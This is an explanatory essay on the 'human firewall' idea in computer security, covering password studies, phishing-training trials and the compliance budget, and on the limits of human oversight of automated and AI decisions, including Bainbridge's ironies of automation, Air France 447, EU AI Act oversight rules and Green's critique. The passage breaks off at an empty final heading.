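# The "human firewall" in computer security and human oversight of AI

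## 1999 to 2009: The "human firewall" campaign and the case that users are not the enemy

In computer security, a human firewall is a workforce seen as a layer of defence that recognises and stops attacks that technical controls miss. The phrase dates from 2001 or earlier. Employers use it in campaigns that tell staff to check their email, guard their passwords and report anything odd. Researchers who study how people cope with security systems reply that most of the failures come from systems that require more than people can do. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because companies and lawmakers rely on people in much the same way to notice when an AI system has gone wrong. In both cases, the question is what anyone can reasonably expect of a person placed as the last safeguard.

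*Firewall Follies* (2002) describes a typical literal firewall as a special-purpose computer with two network plugs, one for the internet and one for the office network, and programmed rules about which traffic may pass. Attackers can get around it by writing to the people behind it. In phishing, they send deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link, give away a password or send money. Employers respond with security awareness training, which uses courses, tests and reminders to teach staff about threats and rules. Usable security is the research field that studies whether people can use security mechanisms as their designers expect. In AI, human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. In one form, called a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide before the system's output takes effect.

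### Forgotten passwords at BT

In the late 1990s the British telephone company BT was spending more and more on resetting passwords that its employees had forgotten. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?*, a group at BT, at the accountants' urging, asked Angela Sasse, a computer scientist at University College London, to find out why "these stupid users" couldn't remember their passwords.

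Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire. About half came from a technology company they call Organization A, and the rest from users in organisations around the world. They followed up with 30 in-depth interviews at Organization A and a construction company, Organization B. They identified four factors: how many passwords people had, what they knew about password content, whether the rules fitted the way they worked, and what they believed about the organisation's security and the sensitivity of its information.

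People with many passwords wrote them down. One employee blamed a rule that forced a change every month. Others numbered their passwords (name1, name2, name3), which satisfied the rules but made the passwords easy to confuse, so they wrote those down too. Adams and Sasse report that 50% of respondents kept some written record of their passwords. The other 50% left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to all.

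Staff were guessing about what made a password secure. One employee thought a wife's maiden name was a safe choice because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, which is sensible reasoning against a person making guesses but not against a cracking program running through a list of names. The password rules also fit poorly with how people worked. Organization A insisted on individual passwords where teams wanted to share one, while Organization B imposed group passwords on personal material such as email, and its staff rejected them. These users were asking for more protection than the policy gave them, which is evidence against the view that users only want less bother.

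Adams and Sasse's main contribution is their account of how strict security rules and users' workarounds reinforce each other. Security departments work on the military principle of "need to know" and tell users as little as possible. Users then form their own, usually poor, picture of the threats and see no point in the rules. The departments know little about how people work, so they write rules that get in the way. Staff find ways round them, and every workaround lowers their regard for security as a whole. The department catches a few offenders, takes this as proof that users are "inherently insecure", and brings in stricter rules that demand more effort, which leads to more workarounds. One employee reasoned that, since everyone knew about the post-it with the password in the drawer, it might as well go on the screen.

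Adams and Sasse found that most users were security-conscious as long as they saw a need for it. At Organization B, where security was weak and the threats were obvious, people's handling of their own passwords was exemplary. Adams and Sasse concluded that departments should drop the need-to-know principle, explain the threats and design security mechanisms around users' work. Organization A installed a program that tried to crack employees' passwords and gave constructive advice to those whose passwords it cracked.

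Adams and Sasse's 139 questionnaires came from a small, self-selected sample, with half the respondents at one company. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and nobody observed it. Interviews are a good way to discover a mechanism like the vicious circle, but a poor way to measure how common it is. Adams and Sasse also had no data on break-ins, so they could not show that kinder rules lead to fewer break-ins.

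*Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, a follow-up by Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich, provided harder evidence from six months of logs from BT's password helpdesk and a survey of 144 employees, who had 16 passwords each on average. BT's security staff had blamed the rising number of resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", meaning people who needed six or more resets in a month. The logs showed that 91.7% of resets came from everyone else, which refutes that explanation. The paper also infers that more than 90% of users cannot cope with passwords. This doesn't follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not users, and the threshold of six a month is so high that almost any struggling employee would fall below it.

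### The Human Firewall Council

On 1 October 2001, two years after *Users Are Not the Enemy*, a consortium of government, industry and nonprofit organisations called the Human Firewall Council announced the campaign that popularised the slogan. *Human Firewall launches campaign* (Caterinicchia, 2001) lists the council's American charter members. They were Doug Erwin, the acting chairman, who ran PentaSafe Security Technologies; the national coordinator of the FBI's InfraGard group; Merrill Lynch's chief security officer; a partner in Ernst & Young's security consulting division; a research leader at Giga Information Group; and Charles Cresson Wood, an independent consultant. It is unclear who first used the phrase "human firewall".

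Wood wrote the council's manifesto, which visitors to its website could sign, and used it to call on management to take "a more integrated approach" that recognised the "pivotal role" of people. Wood included contractors, temporary staff, volunteers and the workers of outsourcing firms among these people, as well as employees. Wood argued that worsening security showed the emphasis on technology was not working. Adams and Sasse had also complained of a technical bias. If they disagreed with the campaign at this stage, it was about who has to change.

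The best argument for the slogan is that it treats people as an asset and asks for policy as well as technology. A person can notice that a request is strange when no programmed rule covers it. In eWeek's *Beefing Up Security With a Human Firewall* (2001), Wood argues for writing security into codes of conduct, training and performance reviews. The article gives the bank Doral Financial as an example. Its security manager, Juan Diaz Pinales, reported directly to the chief executive, and employees had to read a manual and pass a test before they could use the bank's systems. Within eight months, the bank had quadrupled the number of suspicious activities it reported to the government, which Pinales attributed to more employees keeping watch. The increase is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, and without knowing how many of the reports were false alarms, nobody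 can tell how much safer the bank became.

Steve Hunt, the council member from Giga, told eWeek that a company with one dollar left in its security budget should spend it on awareness. Two years later, in the trade press article *The human firewall*, Christopher (2003) reported a council survey of more than 1,000 organisations, eight in ten of which lacked even minimal security management practices. The article ran with a list of do's and don'ts headed "Be a human firewall!" Much of the list was sound, but it also told readers to change passwords regularly and to penalise employees who failed to learn and follow the policies. Organization A's staff had blamed the first rule for their written notes and weak passwords, and the second fairly describes one step in the vicious circle. The list was the magazine's and perhaps not the council's, but it shows how easily a manifesto addressed to management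 became a set of demands on staff.

The two camps can recommend different remedies for nearly the same attack. Christopher opens with a helpdesk worker who gives passwords to a caller posing as a harried employee, and treats such lapses as broken links in the human firewall that policy and education should fix. Sasse and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which the caller poses as IT support and asks an employee for a password. In their example, real support staff often call and ask for passwords because nobody has set up administrator accounts on many of the company's PCs, so employees can't tell a fraudulent call from a genuine one. Training employees to refuse these requests would mean training them to refuse their own colleagues. If the company set up the accounts, support staff would have no reason to ask, and any such call would be suspicious.

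### Where the metaphor fails

A 2006 Cisco Press article said that a good employee accepts good security practices and rejects all others, "much like a network firewall only allows authorized traffic". But a network firewall does nothing except filter traffic, and it applies a fixed rule to every packet without tiring. An employee reads email while trying to get other work done, and has no fixed rule to apply, because a filter would usually have blocked any message that matched a known rule.

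The Cisco Press article said that users had to inspect every email, check whether websites were authentic and invent passwords that were hard to break because the security profession had at least partly failed to protect them. It conceded that these decisions take an above-average level of competence, which is unreasonable to require of everyone.

Traffic also passes through a network firewall at one point, whereas an attacker can try every employee in a workforce. Christopher describes "war mumbling", in which a thief rings one customer service representative after another and mumbles through the identity questions until somebody gives up and hands over the password. Suppose each representative would turn away 19 such callers out of 20. A thief who makes 20 calls still has about a 64% chance of getting through (1 − 0.95²⁰), if each call is independent of the others. Better training raises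 the share of callers turned away, but it does little to stop a thief willing to make more calls unless somebody reports the early attempts and the company warns the other representatives.

Sasse and Rashid write in *Human Factors Knowledge Area* that the underlying mistake is to treat people as components whose behaviour organisations can specify with policies and control with sanctions. Alert employees are still useful, but staying alert takes effort and they can only do so much of it. By the end of the 2000s, researchers were asking how much effort it took.

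### Effort as a budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. Compliance depended on how employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks they perceived for themselves and the company. The researchers used the term "compliance budget" for the limited effort that employees will put into security before they start to work around it. They argued that managers should manage this effort as carefully as money, because it can limit what any security measure achieves.

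Employees have a limited tolerance for security tasks, and every task uses some of it. Sasse's later slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, say that the perceived burden accumulates from task to task and matters more than the measurable burden. It includes physical and mental effort, as well as the delay when a mechanism interrupts an employee's real work and they have to start again. In one example, a user spends 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. By then, a reasonable new rule may fail simply because it came last. Some employees store passwords in email folders, or use toy dipping birds and mouse-jigglers to stop their screens from locking. Others stop answering email from home or decline a company laptop, effects that a count of security breaches would miss.

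The journalist Wendy Grossman took up the idea in *Human factors* (2009). She observed that logging on to six machines with six passwords is bearable twice a day, but not if the machines log you out whenever you pause for two minutes. She also saw a limit to the idea. A company can in principle add up what it asks of its staff, but nobody adds up the demands on the public, whose banks, brokers and social networks each set their own and have no reason to coordinate.

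"Budget" is also a metaphor, and a less precise one than it sounds. Seventeen interviews can't establish how large the budget is or what unit to measure it in, and Sasse still listed laboratory studies of perceived effort as ongoing work. Not everyone who exhausts the budget gives up, either. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews at a multinational and found that besides complying or not complying, some employees practise "shadow security", devising their own substitutes for the official measures. This fits the 1999 finding about security-conscious users better than exhaustion alone does.

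### Herley's arithmetic

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research took the argument further in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), which argued that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the burden of following it outweighs the harm the attacks do them. Following the advice takes effort from everyone every day, but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

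Users are often told to read a site's web address before trusting it, to avoid phishing. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing each year and supposed that each victim loses 10 hours recovering. Spread over all users, the expected loss is 0.0037 × 10 × 60, or 2.22 minutes per person per year. A user who spends one minute a day reading addresses spends 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the expected loss, even if the precaution works every time. To break even, the daily check would have to take just over a third of a second.

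In general, advice is worthwhile only when its cost is smaller than Δp × H, where Δp is how much the advice reduces a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Herley thought advisers had settled for showing that Δp was above zero and had assigned no value to users' time. Using twice the US minimum wage, Herley valued one hour from each of the 180 million adults online in the United States at a total of $2.6 billion.

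The advice also became more complicated as phishers adapted. They first misspelled a bank's name and later put the correct name in the wrong part of the address, so users had to learn to read domains from right to left. Meanwhile, some real banks used addresses that did not contain the bank's name. Certificate warnings, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm a site's identity, were even less useful. Herley could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates and so triggered no warning, which meant that nearly all warnings came from honest sites with expired or mismatched certificates. Users who had seen only false warnings therefore had good reason to click past them.

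The calculation is strong for the case it covers, a private customer whose bank usually refunds the loss, but weaker for an employee. An employer's loss from one deceived clerk can be worth far more than 10 hours, which raises H. With Herley's 0.37% and a minute a day, a perfect check breaks even once each successful attack causes a loss worth about 1,640 hours, most of a working year. A fraudulent transfer or a stolen customer database could easily cost that much. So an employer may be right to want the minute even though the employee, who makes the effort and bears little of the loss, has little reason to spend it. The compliance budget describes the same conflict of interest from the employee's side.

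The word "rational" is also a little too strong. The sum shows that users lose very little on average by ignoring the advice, but not that they ignore it for that reason. Inattention would lead to the same behavior. Herley admits that data on most attacks are too scarce to say what following the advice would achieve, and adds that much of the advice is beneficial when each piece is considered separately.

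Adams and Sasse's remedy was for security departments to teach users more about threats. Herley thought instead that the security profession needed educating, and proposed that it retire outdated advice, rank what remained, and direct teaching at the people most at risk. One of Herley's examples was PhishGuru, a system that teaches people about phishing only after they have responded to a fake phishing message. Researchers had already begun to try it outside the laboratory.

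## 2010 to 2026: Trials of whether training makes employees a defence

PhishGuru's method has since become standard practice. Organisations send their own staff fake phishing messages (simulated phishing) and immediately show teaching material to anyone who clicks (embedded training). The rationale is that people learn by doing and that feedback works best straight after a mistake. Vendors have built a multi-billion-dollar industry on this method, and the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends monthly simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations.

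### Why a trial needs an untrained group

Click rates are hard to interpret because they depend so much on the lure, the false story in the message. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten lures that UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, sent to its staff. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation notice in January and the password request in June would see clicks fall by 94% even if staff had learned nothing.

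Some of the early field studies that reported falling click rates had no untrained group, so weaker lures could explain their results. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which employees get training, sending everyone the same lures and comparing the two groups.

### What the controlled trials found

Deanna Caputo and colleagues published an early randomised trial in 2014. According to Ho and colleagues, the trial showed no significant difference between trained and untrained employees after three rounds of simulated phishing.

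*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported a much larger trial at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and half did not. The group assigned to training clicked more often, 3,593 times compared with 3,087, and took 27% more dangerous actions.

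Lain and colleagues looked for an explanation in a questionnaire that 151 employees completed. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some of them may have thought that the company had just stopped a real attack. This explanation is plausible, but the sample is small, and nobody checked whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

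UC San Diego Health told its staff to "Be a Human Firewall", so its trial is close to a direct test of the slogan. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and ran for eight monthly rounds in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them.

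Training helped a little. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, a summary for the public, gives the reduction as 2%, which is easy to misread because the paper's figure is 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten lures, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, against 12.0% of the trained groups. The trained groups' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in a model that adjusted for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. The style of training made little difference, since all four trained groups averaged between 11.9% and 12.2%.

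The two large trials therefore found effects of training in opposite directions, and nobody has fully explained why. In both trials, the effect was small compared with the difference between an easy lure and a hard one.

### Why training does so little

Embedded training reaches only the people who click. In a typical round at UC San Diego Health, about a tenth of the staff clicked, and the rest received no training. Yet avoiding one lure was a poor predictor of avoiding the next. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

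When employees did reach the training, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and more than three-quarters within a minute. They completed only 24% of them. Volunteers in one laboratory study had spent 15 minutes on their training, which may be why laboratory results looked so much better. The completion rate was 23% for a person's first session and 24% for later ones, so staff were uninterested from the start. The compliance budget would instead suggest that they had grown tired of the exercises.

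More encouragingly, among employees assigned to interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than those who hadn't. This may be a selection effect, because people who finish an optional security exercise are probably more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that if carefulness fully explained the result, people who finished the static training should have shown a similar advantage, and they didn't. But finishing the static training took little more than scrolling to a button, while finishing the interactive exercise meant answering every question, so the exercise could still have selected for more careful people. Comparing the randomised groups can't resolve this either, because so few people finished the training that even a real 19% benefit would barely change a group's average.

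Repeat clicking is just as easy to misread. An earlier click can reveal who was already at risk, perhaps because of their job or their skill with computers, rather than a habit that training has failed to break. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 17 campaigns that an American university ran from 2016 to 2020, covering 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one simulated message clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for people who hadn't. If one employee in ten had a constant 40% chance of clicking on each message, and everyone else a constant 8% chance, the two figures would be about 19% and 10% without any habit.

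Hydari and colleagues found that a click seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points before they corrected for stable differences between employees, and by 1.4 points afterwards. From this they estimate that such differences may explain 85–90% of the apparent persistence. Their preferred model, which also corrects for how past behaviour determines who gets trained, gives 7.1 points, and they treat 1.4 and 7.1 as lower and upper bounds. Stable differences therefore explain most of the repetition only if the true figure is below about 5.8 points (half of 11.6), which is fairly likely but not established. If they do, a list of repeat clickers mainly identifies people who need better technical protection or a different workflow, and sending them back to the same training page is unlikely to help.

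Even the lower bound is above zero, so a click followed by a training page made the next click slightly more likely. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were also a little more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues call this a "phishing-test paradox", in which a friendly page may teach people that clicking has no consequences. This fits the feeling of safety that Lain's respondents described. However, everyone at the university who clicked got a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. The increase in clicking almost vanished when the page combined an emotional message with a prompt to report. But each page was tied to a particular lure, and the emotional pages followed only lures that played on curiosity, so the lures might be responsible.

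### Would compulsory training do better?

Employees in both large trials could close the training page, and Lain and colleagues left open whether compulsory training would work. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied compulsory training among about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group. Anyone who fell for a simulated message had to finish a short course before going back to work. The share of messages that succeeded dropped from 8.5% in January 2024 to 4.2%, with most of the drop in the first six months.

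The study had no untrained control group. The researchers randomly divided employees into 30 groups to stop colleagues warning each other, but gave everyone the same training. January was the only baseline. The lures varied from month to month, with success rates from 0% to 36%, and the lowest monthly figure came in August, when many employees were on holiday. During hiring periods, new recruits made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. That could mean that the training works, or that newcomers don't yet know what the company's real emails look like.

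Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one message did not fall for another, and credit the immediate feedback. Chance alone would produce a figure at least that high. Each employee received about ten messages, and on average 5.1% of messages succeeded. If every message had that same chance of fooling every person, 78% of those who fell for one would not fall for another. The halving may still be partly real, but the study can't show how much of it training caused.

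Compulsory training looks less effective when there is something to compare it with. All staff at UC San Diego Health must take an annual security course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group. They instead compared employees by how long ago they had taken the course, reasoning that its lessons should fade over some months, as they do in studies that use quizzes. Employees who had finished the course within the past month failed phishing tests about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date.

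*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) did include an untrained group, at an American financial technology company. One group of employees had lectures, a second had lectures and interactive exercises, and a third was trained only after the study. Among the 12,511 who completed it, 10.5% of the trained staff clicked on a simulated phishing message, against 9.8% of the untrained. Neither this difference nor the difference in reporting was statistically significant. But the untrained group had only 462 people, because the company's regulators expected nearly everyone to be trained on time. This made the margin of error nearly three points either way, so the trial is good evidence against a large effect but could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

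### One click and one report

A phisher often needs only one person to click. If an email reaches 20 people and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If training lowers each person's chance to 8%, roughly the improvement at UC San Diego Health, the chance of at least one click is still 81%. It would fall to 10% only if each person clicked on about one in 190 messages.

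Training that cuts clicks by a fifth therefore helps very little where a single click is enough to let an attacker in. It helps more where the damage grows with each victim, as when every stolen account costs money, because the harm then also falls by roughly a fifth. Assuming that clicks are independent also makes the example slightly too pessimistic, because a weak lure may fool nobody and a strong one may fool several people at once.

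Reporting follows the same arithmetic, but in the defender's favour. If each of the 20 people has a 10% chance of reporting the email, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. One report can be enough for the security team to block the link and remove the message from everyone else's inbox, if it comes early and somebody acts on it.

Lain and colleagues also tested this at their partner company, which added a reporting button to the email program of about 21,000 employees. The employees kept using it at a steady rate for 15 months. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30–40% within half an hour. For a phishing email sent to 100 people, the researchers expect between 8 and 25 reports, with one inside five minutes "with high probability". That is correct for 25 reports, where the chance is about 93%, but with 8 reports it is only 57%. After half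 an hour, the chance is above 90% in both cases.

A reporting system also has to handle false alarms. The researchers put the accuracy of reports at 68%, but most of the reported emails were the company's own phishing simulations. Of the 7,191 others, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18% were malicious. The scheme was practical because software screened the reports first and left the IT department with about 1.5 emails a day to judge by hand. In the last five months of the study, the reports led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns, made up of 28,830 emails.

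The speed of reporting matters most, but there is less evidence on it. Rozema and Davis measured whether the first report of each lure came before the first click. It did for 9 of the 17 lures that attracted both, typically by about half an hour. Reports came first often enough to be useful, but only if the security team or its software responds within minutes. Training made no significant difference to whether reports came first either, though 17 lures are too few to show one.

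Other measures did more than training to prevent clicks or limit the damage. In Lain's trial, a short warning above the simulated emails cut clicks by 64%. But the company put warnings only on its simulations, so employees saw no false alarms. In ordinary use, some warnings would appear on legitimate emails, and employees might learn to ignore them, as Herley's users did with certificate warnings. Ho and colleagues favour password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, and logins that require a physical device as well as a password. Both can stop a deceived employee from handing over an account, but they don't protect against malicious attachments.

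### Weakest link, firewall or partner

*In Defence of the Human Factor* (Mc Mahon, 2020) argues that people should no longer be called "the weakest link" in security. It traces the phrase's popularity to a 2000 book by the security writer Bruce Schneier and a 2002 book by the former hacker Kevin Mitnick and William Simon. Technology is weak too, since Apple alone issued about 20 security updates for its phone software in 2019. Blaming users is popular because it is cheaper than repairing the system. Better filters also leave people with less practice at recognising the phishing emails that get through.

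The count of updates measures repairs as well as faults, so it doesn't show which link is weakest. Mc Mahon argues more convincingly that blame isolates victims and makes it harder for them to warn others. In Lain's trial, 6% of the untrained employees who did something dangerous reported the email straight afterwards. These reports are especially valuable because they tell the security team which account to lock, but employees who expect punishment have a good reason not to send them. Even if people are the weakest link in a particular company, training them may not be the best way to improve its security.

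*Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes treating people as partners instead. It sorts security measures into three approaches. Constraining approaches limit what people can do, for example by filtering email, blocking attachments or enforcing rules. Considering approaches, which include most of usable security, make the technology easier to use correctly. Enabling approaches identify and support what people do well. After a phishing attack, a company taking this approach would ask why a few employees noticed and reported the message, and what would help others do the same. Under this proposal, companies would combine all three.

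This can sound like a friendlier name for the human firewall. The Human Firewall Council also called people pivotal, and the article says that people can be "a wall of defense". The training it describes would motivate everyone, from employees to top management, to act as a "security sensor".

The first real difference is that a firewall fails when it lets one attack through, whereas a network of sensors can miss most attacks and still raise the alarm, which is a much more reasonable thing to ask of busy people. The second is that partners have a say in the rules. When employees work around a policy, the article suggests this may be a sign that the policy is wrong, much as Adams and Sasse did in 1999. The good employee in the Cisco Press article had no say in the rules.

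The proposal has its own risks, because the "extra-role behavior" it aims to encourage, meaning useful work beyond a person's job, also draws on the compliance budget. The article acknowledges that research on enabling approaches is scarce and lists how to measure their benefits as an open question. Lain's reporting button is among the best evidence it cites, and the company in that study asked very little of its employees. Reporting took a click or two, 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer in 15 months, and software and paid staff handled the rest of the work.

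## 1983 to 2026: How people became the required safeguard over automated decisions

Engineers encountered problems with human safeguards long before anyone used the term "human firewall". As factories, power stations and aircraft were automated, companies kept operators to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this job harder while appearing to make it easier.

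### The work that automation leaves over

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the cases the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult, and they lose the practice they need to handle those cases. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting. After watching a computer do the work for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet operators have to take over when the plant is malfunctioning, which requires more skill than usual.

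Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is also hard. Drawing on experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

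Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make them, it is unclear why it should be good enough to pick out the bad ones. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule, because someone who could never calculate the fastest route across a city can still see that a suggested route runs into a river. The objection is strongest where a bad decision looks much like a good one, as it often does in lending or hiring.

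The half-hour limit applies less well to checking automated decisions. A loan officer who reviews one recommendation after another has something to decide each time, unlike an operator watching a steady dial. The loss of practice could affect both.

Bainbridge suggested simulator training and regular periods of manual control, and observed that the most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators get the least practice. Some failures happen too fast for any operator to respond. Bainbridge wrote that if no reliable automatic response to them exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

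### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Someone with this bias may act on bad advice despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The bias can be hard to distinguish from good sense, because the system is usually right and relying on it saves time. But the reviewer is there to catch the rare errors, and one who has learned to trust the system is less able to do so.

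When the reviewer misses an error, people tend to blame the reviewer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. But the nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose,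 the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which made the correct move seem like a mistake. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, which left only the pilots to blame.

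The case fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but it fits the phrase "little power to prevent" less well. The pilots could have recovered the plane, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to do so. But their employer and the aircraft's designers had made the right response much less likely, which is a reason for them to share the blame with the pilots. Elish also grants that automation has made flying much safer overall, and that some operators avoid being blamed. For example, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

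In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see a similar shift of responsibility in AI, where developers leave users and front-line staff to notice and control risks. They point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so searching for the part or person that failed may miss the cause.

### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union (EU) has nonetheless made human reviewers central to its rules on automated decisions. Its data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

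Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply it in a form that people can effectively oversee. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of their own possible automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

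A provider can guarantee some of these abilities more easily than others. An engineer can install a stop button and an inspector can test it. Awareness of automation bias is harder to guarantee because it is a state of mind, and an overseer who knows about the bias may still have it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because an overseer who sees an error can't correct it without the power to overrule the system.

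The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of them. But the software's false matches will often be between people who look alike, and a likeness that fools one reviewer will probably fool the other, so the true figure could be much closer to 20%.

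None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July to postpone them. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028.

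Johann Laux, who leads a research project on oversight law at Oxford, had attributed the planned delay to a lack of technical standards. Discussing the Act's oversight rule on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast before the amendment passed, Laux said we should think of humans "sometimes as the last line of defense" in managing risk. Laux worried about how companies would show that they had met the training duty. An employer could give an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then record the training as done. To know whether the instructions worked, somebody would have to test the overseer afterwards, which is slower and more expensive. Employers face the same choice with phishing training, where they can count completed courses or test what employees learned.

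The idea of human review as a safeguard is spreading beyond Europe. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as the default answer in American policy on government AI.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials remain free to overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

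Green first denies this. In the research Green reviews, people often fail to recognise an algorithm's mistakes. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule the software, they frequently make the outcome worse. Explanations of how the software reached its answer don't reliably help.

If reviewers can't catch an algorithm's errors, requiring human review leaves the algorithm as faulty as before but makes it easier to defend. In Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a software score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion thus became a reason to accept the tool. Laux similarly remarks that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop.

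Finally, the arrangement shifts blame to the people who check the software's output. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after face recognition software produced a false match, and the city's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The work may well have been sloppy, but a department that blames only its investigators never has to ask whether it should have bought the software, and the vendor isn't held responsible.

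Green would require a government agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. An agency that couldn't show that its reviewers catch errors could no longer cite them as a safeguard. Bainbridge had advised engineers that some processes should not be built, and Green's proposal extends that advice to governments.

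The first step is better supported than the second. Evidence that reviewers miss many errors doesn't show that agencies would use fewer bad algorithms without the policies. Wisconsin's court might have accepted the risk scores anyway, with fewer limits. Green's alternative also depends on human judgement, but its public reviewers would examine one system at length with evidence in front of them, whereas an official may have to spot one bad recommendation among hundreds.

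### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

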